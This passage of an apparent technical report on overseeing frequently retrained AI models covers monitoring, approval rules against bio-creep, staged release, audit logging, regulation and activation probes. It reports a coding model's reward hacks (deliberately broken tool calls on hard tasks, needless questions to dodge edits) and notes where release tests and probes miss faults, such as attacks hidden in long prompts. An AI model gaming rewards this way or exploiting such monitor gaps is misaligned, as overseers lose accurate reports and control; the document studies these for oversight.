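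When one fault affects many streams, a single monitor on the pooled traffic is usually even faster, because it only has to detect that something has changed, not where. If Tab's failure rate doubled across all streams, the pooled monitor would detect it in 13 seconds by the formula, while the separate monitors would take hours. But if the rate doubles in only one of the 1,000 streams, the overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.1001%, and the pooled monitor needs days at best. Overseers therefore need the pooled monitor for speed and the separate ones for faults that affect only a few users.

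## How can frequent updates be approved safely?

Monitors find a faulty version only after it is serving users. An approval rule can stop it before release, usually by testing each candidate against the version in service. But a system can get much worse under such a rule even if engineers run every test correctly.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a company approves any update that is at most 0.1 percentage points worse than its predecessor, measured by the share of tasks completed. Some tolerance is sensible, because no test can prove two versions exactly equal and an update may bring other benefits, such as speed. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, however, a 30-day month contains 144 updates, and the permitted loss is

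$$144 \times 0.1 = 14.4 \text{ points}$$

If a rule allows each update to lower a model's task completion rate by up to 0.1 percentage points, a model that starts the month completing 80% of its tasks could fall to 65.6% after 144 updates without breaking the rule. At Tab's 2025 pace of 360 to 480 checkpoints a month, the rate could fall by 36 to 48 points.

Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next, drugs can get slightly worse with each approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the risk is greater for software, because updates are far easier to propose than new drugs.

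The 14.4 points are a worst case. If each update were equally likely to gain or lose 0.1 points, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total change after a month would typically be about 1.2 points in either direction. A large fall requires a consistent downward bias, which can come from an error in the reward or from a company repeatedly giving up a little quality to make its model cheaper to run.

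A smaller margin would help only if tests could detect such small losses. Suppose a test suite has 1,000 tasks, and the old and new versions get different results on 5% of them. Chance alone then shifts the measured difference by about 0.7 points. Engineers who block an update only when the fall is statistically significant, at the usual 5% level, will miss most falls smaller than about 1.2 points. They would approve 93% of updates that are truly 0.1 points worse. They could instead approve an update only when tests show that any loss is within the margin, but they would need about 310,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of approving an update exactly as good as its predecessor.

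### Comparing with a fixed version

Engineers can prevent bio-creep by comparing every candidate with the same fixed version. If each update has to be within 0.1 points of January's version, the total loss cannot exceed 0.1 points, however many updates follow. A fixed comparison also makes slow losses easier to detect. After 20 updates that each lose 0.1 points, there is about an 88% chance of detecting the two-point fall with the suite of 1,000 tasks.

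A fixed reference does not protect later gains, though. If the model improves from 80% in January to 90% in March, the rule still allows it to fall back to 79.9%.

The reference also becomes outdated when conditions change. Suppose programmers move to new software libraries, and January's version, which completed 80% of that month's tasks, completes only 60% of June's. If engineers test on June's tasks, a candidate that also completes 60% will pass, although a model trained on recent code could do far better. If they test on January's tasks, they may reject a good candidate because it can no longer use functions that programmers have abandoned. Testing on current tasks against both January's version and a recent one avoids most of these problems, but the company has to keep the old version usable and keep collecting new tasks.

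### An error budget for approvals

Feng and colleagues treat approval as *online hypothesis testing*, an open-ended series of tests in which the developer sees earlier results and can adapt the next proposed update to them. Each test starts from the assumption that the update is unacceptable, and the data have to show otherwise.

Diagnostic programs can be judged by their sensitivity, the share of sick people they detect, and their specificity, the share of healthy people they correctly clear. Under one approval rule, an update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. This rule still allows bio-creep, in which a series of acceptable updates makes the program worse. For example, one update can lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next can gain 1.25 points of sensitivity and lose 2.5 points of specificity.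 With a margin of 5 points, both updates would be acceptable, but together they lower each measure by 1.25 points.

Feng and colleagues require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Their policy tests the update against each version in turn, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, a bad update must pass the comparison with the first version it is unacceptably worse than, so adding more comparisons does not raise the chance of a wrong approval. Each update also has a waiting period, during which the policy can retest it as new data accumulate.

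That leaves the errors that build up over many candidates. Feng and colleagues limit the *bad approval count* (BAC), the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent updates. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one. Write $\alpha_t$ for the chance of wrongly approving candidate $t$ that its tests allow, and $\alpha$ for the total budget. The policy keeps

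$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}} \alpha_t \le \alpha$$

With a budget of 0.2 and tests that each use 0.02, the policy can test ten candidates. It can test an eleventh only after an earlier one leaves the window and frees its 0.02. If the window never ended, the policy would never recover any budget and would eventually be unable to approve anything.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 updates. For Composer, that window would last about three days, and the budget would permit up to about two bad approvals a month. The budget doesn't limit the size of the loss from each bad approval, although the tests catch large losses more easily.

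Their second policy rewards developers who deliver real improvements. It designates some approved versions as *benchmarks*, which have to be at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. It then limits the *bad approval and benchmark ratios* (BABR). The ratio for approvals is

$$\frac{\text{bad approvals}}{1 + \text{new benchmarks}}$$

and the ratio for benchmarks has bad benchmarks on top. With a limit of 0.2, three new benchmarks within the window raise the budget for bad approvals from 0.2 to 0.8. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks and not approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

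They compared both policies with simpler ones in simulations, with 50 runs per scenario and a margin of 5 points on each measure. In the first scenario below, proposals slowly got worse through trades like the one above. In the second, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. The figures are for sensitivity, and specificity follows the same pattern.

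| Approval policy | Slow decline: final version | Ups and downs: final version | Growing data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71% | 92% |
| Test against current version only | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Test against original only | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| BAC | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| BABR | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| Never update | 79% | 70% | 57% |

Testing only against the current version led to bio-creep in the first scenario, where the policy approved about nine updates and lost seven points. Testing only against the original version failed in the second scenario, where the policy approved about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier gains. The two budgeted policies avoided both failures but approved good updates later. In the third scenario, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%, so the drawback was the delay. The delay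 would matter more to a developer whose proposals were all large improvements.

These results assume that patients and data stay the same. In another simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing, so a bad update could look good for a while. The BAC policy ended that simulation with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version. Feng and colleagues also concede that no policy of this kind can limit errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle updates in between. At Composer's pace, two years would cover about 3,500 versions, so the reviews would have to be much more frequent.

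### Approval when conditions change

Quick approval works well when updates are reliable, but caution works better when conditions shift without warning. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns from experience how cautious to be.

The policy runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives each a weight. After each period, it multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{-\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the average loss from the versions that strategy chose and $\lambda$ sets how fast the policy learns. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two strategies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period. With $\lambda = 1.6$, about the value in Feng's simulations, the better one has 58% of the weight after one period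 and 96% after ten.

The system can also abstain, making no prediction and accepting a fixed loss. Abstaining is one of the strategies, so the policy can switch to it when all the others do badly. Feng proves that the average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin, provided that conditions change by no more than a set amount per period. The guarantee is loose, since the margin in the simulations was 60% of the loss from abstaining. It also covers only the average, so losses in some periods can be much higher.

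The best fixed strategy varied across four simulated settings, but Feng's policy with 12 strategies matched or beat it in all of them. Feng also tested the policy on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was retrained every quarter. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.1 over the decade. Approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's policy came close, at about 0.08, because it gradually moved towards approving everything. On ten years of Yelp reviews, testing each update worked best, and Feng's policy did almost as well.

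The method needs correct labels in every period and a harmless way to abstain. Tab can abstain by showing nothing, but its labels are users' reactions, which miss some faults. A hospital that relies on a prediction may have no easy substitute for it.

### Using the same test again

Feng and colleagues tested candidates only on data collected after the developer had proposed them. A company that updates every few hours will be tempted to reuse one test suite, which makes the results too optimistic. On 1,000 tasks, the measured score of a model with a true success rate of 80% varies by about 1.3 points by chance. If a team tests 144 equally good candidates and their chance errors are independent, the top scorer will appear more than three points better than it is. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it grows if developers also adjust their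 training in response to the scores.

Organisers of machine-learning competitions face the same problem, because entrants submit many models against the same hidden data. The Ladder, a method that Blum and Hardt published in 2015, reveals a new score only if an entry clearly beats the best one so far, so entrants learn little from small differences. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods cannot evaluate an update that uses a new kind of input, because the old data do not contain it. These methods also cannot show how a model performs in new conditions. A company must therefore keep replacing part of its test suite and rerunning the reference version on the new tasks.

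### From offline test to full release

Even a good test suite differs from real use, so many software companies release updates in stages. Engineers begin with *offline tests* on saved tasks, where the update cannot harm users.

The next step is *shadow running*, in which the candidate receives copies of real requests and engineers record its answers, but users see only the current version's answers. This can reveal crashes, delays and odd outputs in today's traffic, but it can't show whether users would have accepted the candidate's answers. It is also difficult with agents, because the candidate needs to see the result of its first action, but the user's files show the result of what the current version did. Engineers would have to give the candidate its own copy of the files.

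The candidate then serves a small, randomly chosen share of users, perhaps 1%, and engineers compare it with the current version over the same hours. Limiting the release mainly gives people more time to react. In the earlier example, an automatic monitor needed about 60,000 decisions to detect that the failure rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Tab makes that many decisions in 13 seconds at full traffic, or in 22 minutes at 1% of traffic, and the fault causes about 60 extra failures either way. But if an engineer then takes ten minutes to respond, the total rises to about 2,800 after a full release, compared with fewer than 90 after a release to 1% of users.

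If the comparison goes well, engineers extend the release in steps, for example to 10% of users, then half, then all. If it goes badly, they do a *rollback*, which returns the system to an earlier version. They also have to confirm that each change has reached every server, since Knight Capital's losses in 2012 began with an update that missed one server.

Rolling back to the previous version works for sudden faults but not for bio-creep. After a month of small losses, going back one version would recover 0.1 of the 14.4 points lost. The fixed reference version is therefore also a useful fallback, as long as it still works with the rest of the product.

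Staged release is hard to combine with rapid retraining. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle of Composer's training needs billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. A checkpoint that served 1% of users would take 100 times as long to collect that many tokens. The company would have to shorten the early stages or update less often.

### What Composer's release test could miss

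Jackson and colleagues describe an offline test for Composer. Each training step produces a new checkpoint, which the company tests on CursorBench and other benchmarks. It releases the checkpoint to users only if the tests reveal no "significant" loss of quality.

Jackson and colleagues present the test as a check that the new checkpoint is not worse than the previous one. They do not mention an older reference or define "significant". If the previous checkpoint is the only reference, small losses can accumulate over successive updates, a problem known as bio-creep. The company has also compared versions of Composer on live users, but Jackson and colleagues do not describe this as a condition for releasing each checkpoint.

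Such a test could miss both of Composer's reward hacks. The model made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail anyway, so its score on a benchmark that counts completed tasks would barely change. If 5% of the tasks are hard ones that the model completes one time in five, giving up on all of them lowers the score by one percentage point. If the habit develops evenly over 20 checkpoints, the score drops by only 0.05 points at each. Counting invalid tool calls as well would easily reveal the habit.

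The needless questions are more likely to lower a benchmark score, because a model that asks a question instead of editing fails the task if nobody answers. But benchmark tasks are often clearly specified, and Composer was asking questions to avoid risky edits to real code, so the suite may have contained few tasks that triggered the habit. Staff discovered the habit through monitoring, which suggests that several affected checkpoints had passed the release test. Engineers would be more likely to catch it if they ran the new checkpoint and a month-old one on saved real requests and compared how often each made edits.

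### Rules for planned and accumulated changes

Medical device regulators have dealt with this problem in the most detail. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA authorises a set of future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks, including their cumulative impact.

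The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains a safeguard against bio-creep, though it does not use the term. It recommends that manufacturers compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. In one example, a manufacturer retrains software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients. The new version must raise fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. A similar safeguard applies between products. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, but the law requires a comparison with the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan.

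Manufacturers must not release an update that fails its tests, and even an improvement can fall outside the plan. If the retrained software in the example turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs new authorisation to add that claim. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, including continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates. It also asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about the data.

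The FDA's current guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), reissued in August 2025, is final but not binding. However, a manufacturer who departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law by selling the device. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports research by Dabek and colleagues in which most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use such plans between 2023 and 2025. The FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on plans for medical devices in general, according to *AI as health care* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

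The EU AI Act also allows for planned changes. A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale and again after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

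This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act does not require a comparison of each version with the original. Article 15 sets a minimum by requiring an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, but a loosely written plan could still permit a long decline towards that minimum. For example, if a provider promised only that each version would be within 0.1 points of its predecessor, small losses could accumulate over many updates, which is bio-creep. Nobody has yet tested how strictly authorities will read such plans, because the requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed.

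Trading firms in the EU already have to test an algorithm before they deploy it and again after any material change. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms have to approve, record and timestamp each material change. In February 2026, ESMA warned that frequent small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, so a firm could not safely treat an update as routine just because it happens every day.

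The briefing is non-binding guidance for national supervisors, and ESMA may update it as markets and technology develop. It leaves open how much accumulated change is too much and which earlier version firms should measure it against. The AI Act does not fill this gap because, as ESMA notes, its list of high-risk uses does not currently include algorithmic trading. Firms must review and validate their algorithms every year, which would be a natural time to compare the current version with last year's. But a trading model that updated as often as Composer would go through about 1,750 versions between validations.

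## What must be logged to reconstruct a decision?

Tests before release miss some faults, so people sometimes have to work out what a checkpoint did long after newer ones have replaced it. Suppose a programmer at a payments company accepts a Tab suggestion on 3 March, and the line contains a live database password. The file later goes onto a public website, and three weeks after the suggestion a thief uses the password. The company blames Tab, but Tab's maker suspects the programmer typed the line herself. At its 2025 pace, Tab would have gone through 252 to 336 checkpoints in those three weeks.

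### The contents of a record

An investigator would need eight items to reconstruct the decision. The table gives, for each one, a question that nobody could settle without it.

| Missing item | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Input | Did the password come from the customer's own files or from the model's training? |
| Output | Did Tab suggest the line at all? |
| Exact checkpoint | Which version was at fault, and who else received suggestions from it? |
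| Configuration | Was the filter that blocks passwords switched on? |
| Random seed | If a rerun produces a different line, is that only because the model drew different random numbers? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the system fetch the file with the password, or had the programmer opened it? |
| Time | Was the password already public before Tab suggested it? |
| Training data and reward | Had earlier users' acceptances rewarded the model for copying passwords? |

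An investigator can sometimes work out missing information from other records. The time of a decision and the company's release history usually identify the checkpoint, except during a rollout, when two versions serve users at once. At Tab's pace, there are a dozen or more rollouts a day. The company also has to keep every checkpoint. If each one took up 20 gigabytes, storing 16 a day would require another 320 gigabytes each day.

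Each Tab checkpoint is trained from the previous one, so its record should identify that previous checkpoint, the decisions used in training and the reward version. If a checkpoint suggests passwords, these records could show that users had accepted earlier suggestions containing them. To show that those acceptances caused the behaviour, engineers would have to retrain the model with the acceptances removed and compare the results.

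*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging the usual technical fields is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. In the password case, it would help to know whether the editor displayed the whole line and how long the programmer looked at it. Acceptance after a fifth of a second suggests she didn't read it.

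### How much to keep

At 10 kilobytes per record, a day of Tab's traffic takes up

$$400{,}000{,}000 \times 10\ \text{KB} = 4\ \text{TB}$$

This comes to about 1.5 petabytes a year. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping the latest six months of records would cost about $15,000 a month, which a large software company can afford. Real records may be several times bigger, because a model can read thousands of lines of code before making a suggestion. But the file hardly changes between keystrokes, so the company could save space by storing only the changes.

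Companies may still prefer to keep less, either for privacy or because their agents produce much longer records. They can keep a random sample, or keep full detail only for decisions that looked unusual at the time. But a company that samples the log itself can't go back to the other decisions later, as it could if it logged everything and sampled only which decisions people review.

| Later question | Full log | Random 1% of sessions | Detail for unusual cases only |
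|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in one disputed decision? | Answerable | 1 chance in 100 | Only if something flagged it |
| How common was a fault? | Exact count | Good estimate, unless the fault is very rare | Unknown outside the flagged cases |
| When did a newly discovered fault begin? | Answerable | Roughly | Only if the old flags happened to catch it |
| Did events happen in the required order? | Answerable | Answerable for the sampled sessions | Usually not |

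The sample in the table consists of whole sessions because many rules concern several events. One rule for a shop, from Alamdari and colleagues, forbids shipping a product before payment is confirmed. If the log kept a random 1% of individual events, it would contain both the payment and the shipment for only one order in 10,000. It would also contain many shipments with no payment record, and an auditor could not tell these from violations.

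Keeping only unusual cases saves the most space, but someone has to know in advance what will matter. A suggestion containing a password may look like any other line of code. A sensible compromise is to keep everything for about a month, then keep only a random sample of sessions, the flagged cases and a short entry for every other decision. The short entry might hold only the time, checkpoint, configuration and user's response. At 200 bytes each, these entries would take up 80 gigabytes a day. If a complaint arrives within the month, staff can set aside the full records before the system deletes them.

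### Putting events in order

Suppose one server logs the password suggestion at 14:03:07.120, and another logs that it switched on the password filter at 14:03:07.100. The filter seems to have been on for 20 milliseconds when Tab made the suggestion. But if each clock may be wrong by 50 milliseconds in either direction, the suggestion could have come first. An investigator can be sure of the order only if the two logged times are more than 100 milliseconds apart, and Tab makes about 460 decisions in 100 milliseconds.

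Computers correct their clocks by requesting the time from a reference clock. The reply takes time to arrive, so the computer estimates that delay as half the round trip. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the corrected clock could be wrong by up to 5 milliseconds. Greater accuracy requires special network hardware or satellite receivers.

Stock markets have the strictest rules on timestamps. EU standards introduced in 2018 allow a high-frequency trading firm's clock to differ from international time by at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and require timestamps in steps of one microsecond or finer. Two clocks can be off by 100 microseconds in opposite directions, so events on different machines must be more than 200 microseconds apart for their order to be certain, however fine the steps are. Tab makes about one decision in that time. The American standard is looser. According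 to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), a proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would allow most business clocks an error of 50 milliseconds, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports an error of one second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

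Engineers can also work out the order of events without accurate clocks. In a method that Leslie Lamport published in 1978, each machine numbers its events and attaches the current number to every message it sends. A machine that receives a message sets its own counter higher than both its previous number and the one in the message. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect, although a lower number does not prove that one event caused another. In the password case, it is even simpler to give every configuration a version number and record with each decision which version was in use, so that the investigator can see whether the filter was on.

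### Revealing altered records

Cryptographic hashes can reveal edits to a log, which a company may be tempted to make during a dispute. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single character in the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same hash.

Take four records: $r_1$ switches the password filter off, $r_2$ is the suggestion, $r_3$ is the acceptance and $r_4$ switches the filter back on. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

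$$h_1 = H(r_1), \quad h_2 = H(h_1, r_2), \quad h_3 = H(h_2, r_3), \quad h_4 = H(h_3, r_4)$$

If someone later removes the password from $r_2$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ all change. The company could recalculate all the hashes to hide the edit, so the method works only if an outsider already holds the original $h_4$.

A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes in pairs instead:

$$h_{12} = H(H(r_1), H(r_2)), \quad h_{34} = H(H(r_3), H(r_4)), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$$

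The auditor holds only the root. To prove that $r_3$ is unaltered, the company supplies $r_3$, the hash of $r_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the original, without seeing the other three records. For a day of 400 million records, the proof needs 29 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. With a chain, the auditor would have to process every record after the disputed one.

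Neither method shows that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything. If Tab's server never logged the suggestion, every hash would still match. A company that sends out a root once an hour can also change anything logged since the last root without being detected. To find missing events, an auditor needs a second, independent record, such as one kept by the programmer's editor. In US share trading, both the firm that sends an order and the firm that receives it generally have to report it, so an order with only one report is a sign that a record is missing.

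### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The log shows what Tab suggested on 3 March. An investigator would have to rerun the checkpoint to find out whether Tab would have suggested the same line given a slightly different file. That comparison is informative only if rerunning the original input reproduces the original output, and often it does not.

Rounding is one reason that rerunning a model on the same input can give a different output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference like this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Greater precision makes this rarer, but *Understanding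 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that it cannot guarantee identical results.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model can give a fixed result for a given batch and still give a different one when the same request is processed in another batch. Other users' requests therefore affect the output, and recording the random seed does not capture this.

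Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified batch size as the main cause in September 2025. It sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a large open model that always chose the most probable token, and received 80 different answers. With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that their deterministic modes are still noticeably slower.

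Researchers are trying to reduce this overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, checks it with a fixed order of calculation and redoes any part that doesn't match. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the extra work is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs to be reproducible, but someone has to choose that share before anyone knows which decisions will be disputed. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary, and makes output reproducible by scheduling and padding the batches instead.

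*DiFR* (2025) notes that even batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical output only if the model, software and type of chip stay the same. The recorded configuration should therefore include the software version and type of chip, and the company has to keep older software and chips available. Where this is impractical, an auditor can use *DiFR*'s method to check whether a recorded output is consistent with the stated model, allowing for small numerical differences.

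The log needs the results of an agent's tool calls as well as the calls, because a web page or customer's balance that the agent looked up in March may be different in April. An investigator can then feed the old results back to the model when reconstructing the decision.

Reproducible calculation also matters for the update loop. If the training software calculates slightly different probabilities from the server that made the decisions, a method like Tab's no longer learns from exactly the policy that users saw. In September 2025 the SGLang team, working with the slime project, built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels to make reinforcement-learning training fully reproducible. If a company had trained a checkpoint in this way and later deleted it, an investigator could rebuild it from the same starting checkpoint, data and reward.

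### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US shares and options, is a very large example of this kind of logging. Before it existed, regulators had to piece together activity from each market's separate records, which was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a common system, and they reported that it was complete in July 2024.

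The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) works. Exchanges and brokers report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Each gives the order its own identifier, and the system links these identifiers to trace the order from start to finish. Reports are due by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade. Firms have two more days to correct errors, and regulators receive the corrected and linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. Tab would have gone through 72 to 96 checkpoints in six days. Because of this delay, regulators can use the CAT to explain a crash but not to stop one.

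The planners expected about 58 billion records per trading day, or 14.6 trillion a year, but the 2024 total was 154 trillion. The SEC estimated the annual cost at $55.8 million in 2016, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly one dollar per million records at the 2024 volume.

Much of the saving comes from keeping less data and processing it more slowly. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC approved further cuts on 27 March 2026. The operators may now delete all data after three years, options market makers' quotes after six months and most intermediate data after 15 days. An investigation that begins four years after a trade would need records from another source.

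On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the system. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it appoints, and Congress, rather than the industry, would fund the system. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

### Retention and privacy

A log detailed enough to settle disputes also attracts thieves. Tab's log would hold customers' unpublished code and any passwords in it, so a full record of the 3 March decision would contain a second copy of the leaked password. The head of the American Securities Association called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

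The SEC responded by removing most of the personal data. The original plan was to store social security numbers, but in 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave these out, along with birth dates and account numbers. It did the same for Americans' names, addresses and birth years in 2025, and in January 2026 it allowed the operators to delete the older data. Brokers now convert each social security number into a code, and a separate system converts that code into a customer identifier, which lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers without seeing a name. When they need the name, they request it from the broker through an older system. The identifier is less reliable for foreign customers, who may have more than one.

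An AI company could likewise separate users' identities from their records and replace passwords with placeholders before storing the input. But a placeholder can hide the detail in dispute. An auditor could tell that Tab had suggested a password, but not whether it was the stolen one. The company could also encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer leaves.

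A company can delete a record from a tamper-evident log without breaking the log. If the log is a Merkle tree, the company can erase the record and keep its hash, so auditors can still verify everything else. If the record was short and predictable, someone could guess its contents and confirm the guess against the hash. Engineers prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, then erasing the number along with the record. Deletion does destroy evidence about training. If a company erases the interactions from March, nobody can later check whether training on them caused the model to copy passwords, although any checkpoint trained on them may still do so.

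### Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and support the monitoring of the system's operation. For most systems, Article 12 does not list the fields to record. Since the logs must help to identify substantial modifications, a system that retrains itself should at least record every change of checkpoint. However, a provider could satisfy the wording without recording the random seed or the reward.

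Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary and often gives people the right to have it erased. The AI Act therefore does not settle the conflict between retention and privacy, and providers have to justify their retention periods under both laws.

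Under *Article 113*, both duties apply from the same dates as the duty of human oversight, which are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Like that duty, they probably don't cover code completion or share trading. Neither article expressly requires a provider to keep the model versions named in its logs. A high-risk system that updated at Tab's pace would go through more than 2,000 checkpoints in six months, and its provider could keep every log entry but be unable to rerun any decision because it had not kept the checkpoints.

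## What can interpretability tools reveal?

Interpretability tools examine the calculations a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Even a complete log of those inputs and outputs reveals little about the calculations. Some tools require little enough computation to run on every decision. Others take hours of expert work per decision, so they are better suited to investigations after something has gone wrong.

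### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an *activation*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tests those numbers for one property.

Suppose engineers want to know when a request to Tab contains a live password. They collect a few thousand requests, label each one as containing a password or not, run them all through the model, and save the activations from one layer, averaged over the tokens. Then they look for a direction that separates the two classes. The simplest choice is the difference between the class averages:

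$$w = \mu_{\text{password}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$$

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, then $w$ would be $(2, -1)$. The score of an activation $x$ is $w \cdot x$, so the two averages score 5 and 0. A new request with the activation $(2.5, 1)$ scores 4, which suggests that it contains a password. The engineers then choose a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of harmless requests exceed.

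A probe reads activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little work. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) reports 0.0037 milliseconds per probe on four processor threads, compared with 158 milliseconds for a small text classifier. At those speeds and 4,600 decisions per second, a probe on Tab would use less than 2% of one such processor's time, while the classifier would need about 730 processors.

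A probe detects only what someone thought to label. It can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. For example, a model can represent a password without using it in its suggestion.

### Accuracy, and what happens when inputs change

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical advice. They used activations from layer 31 of 80 in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and trained the probes on artificial examples written by GPT-4o. On six outside datasets, the probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes matched medium-sized language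 models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation.

The figures look weaker at a low false alarm rate. With false alerts limited to 1% of harmless cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. On Tab's traffic, that 1% would be about 4 million false alerts a day, so a probe makes more sense as the first stage in a chain of monitors than as the final check. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o classifies stakes. Single words could cause errors too. A question about carrying a food delivery out through emergency exit doors was classified as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

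*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious weakness in probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. The probe averages over all tokens, so a 100-token attack makes up half of what it averages in a 200-token prompt, but only one part in 9,000 in a 900,000-token prompt full of ordinary code.

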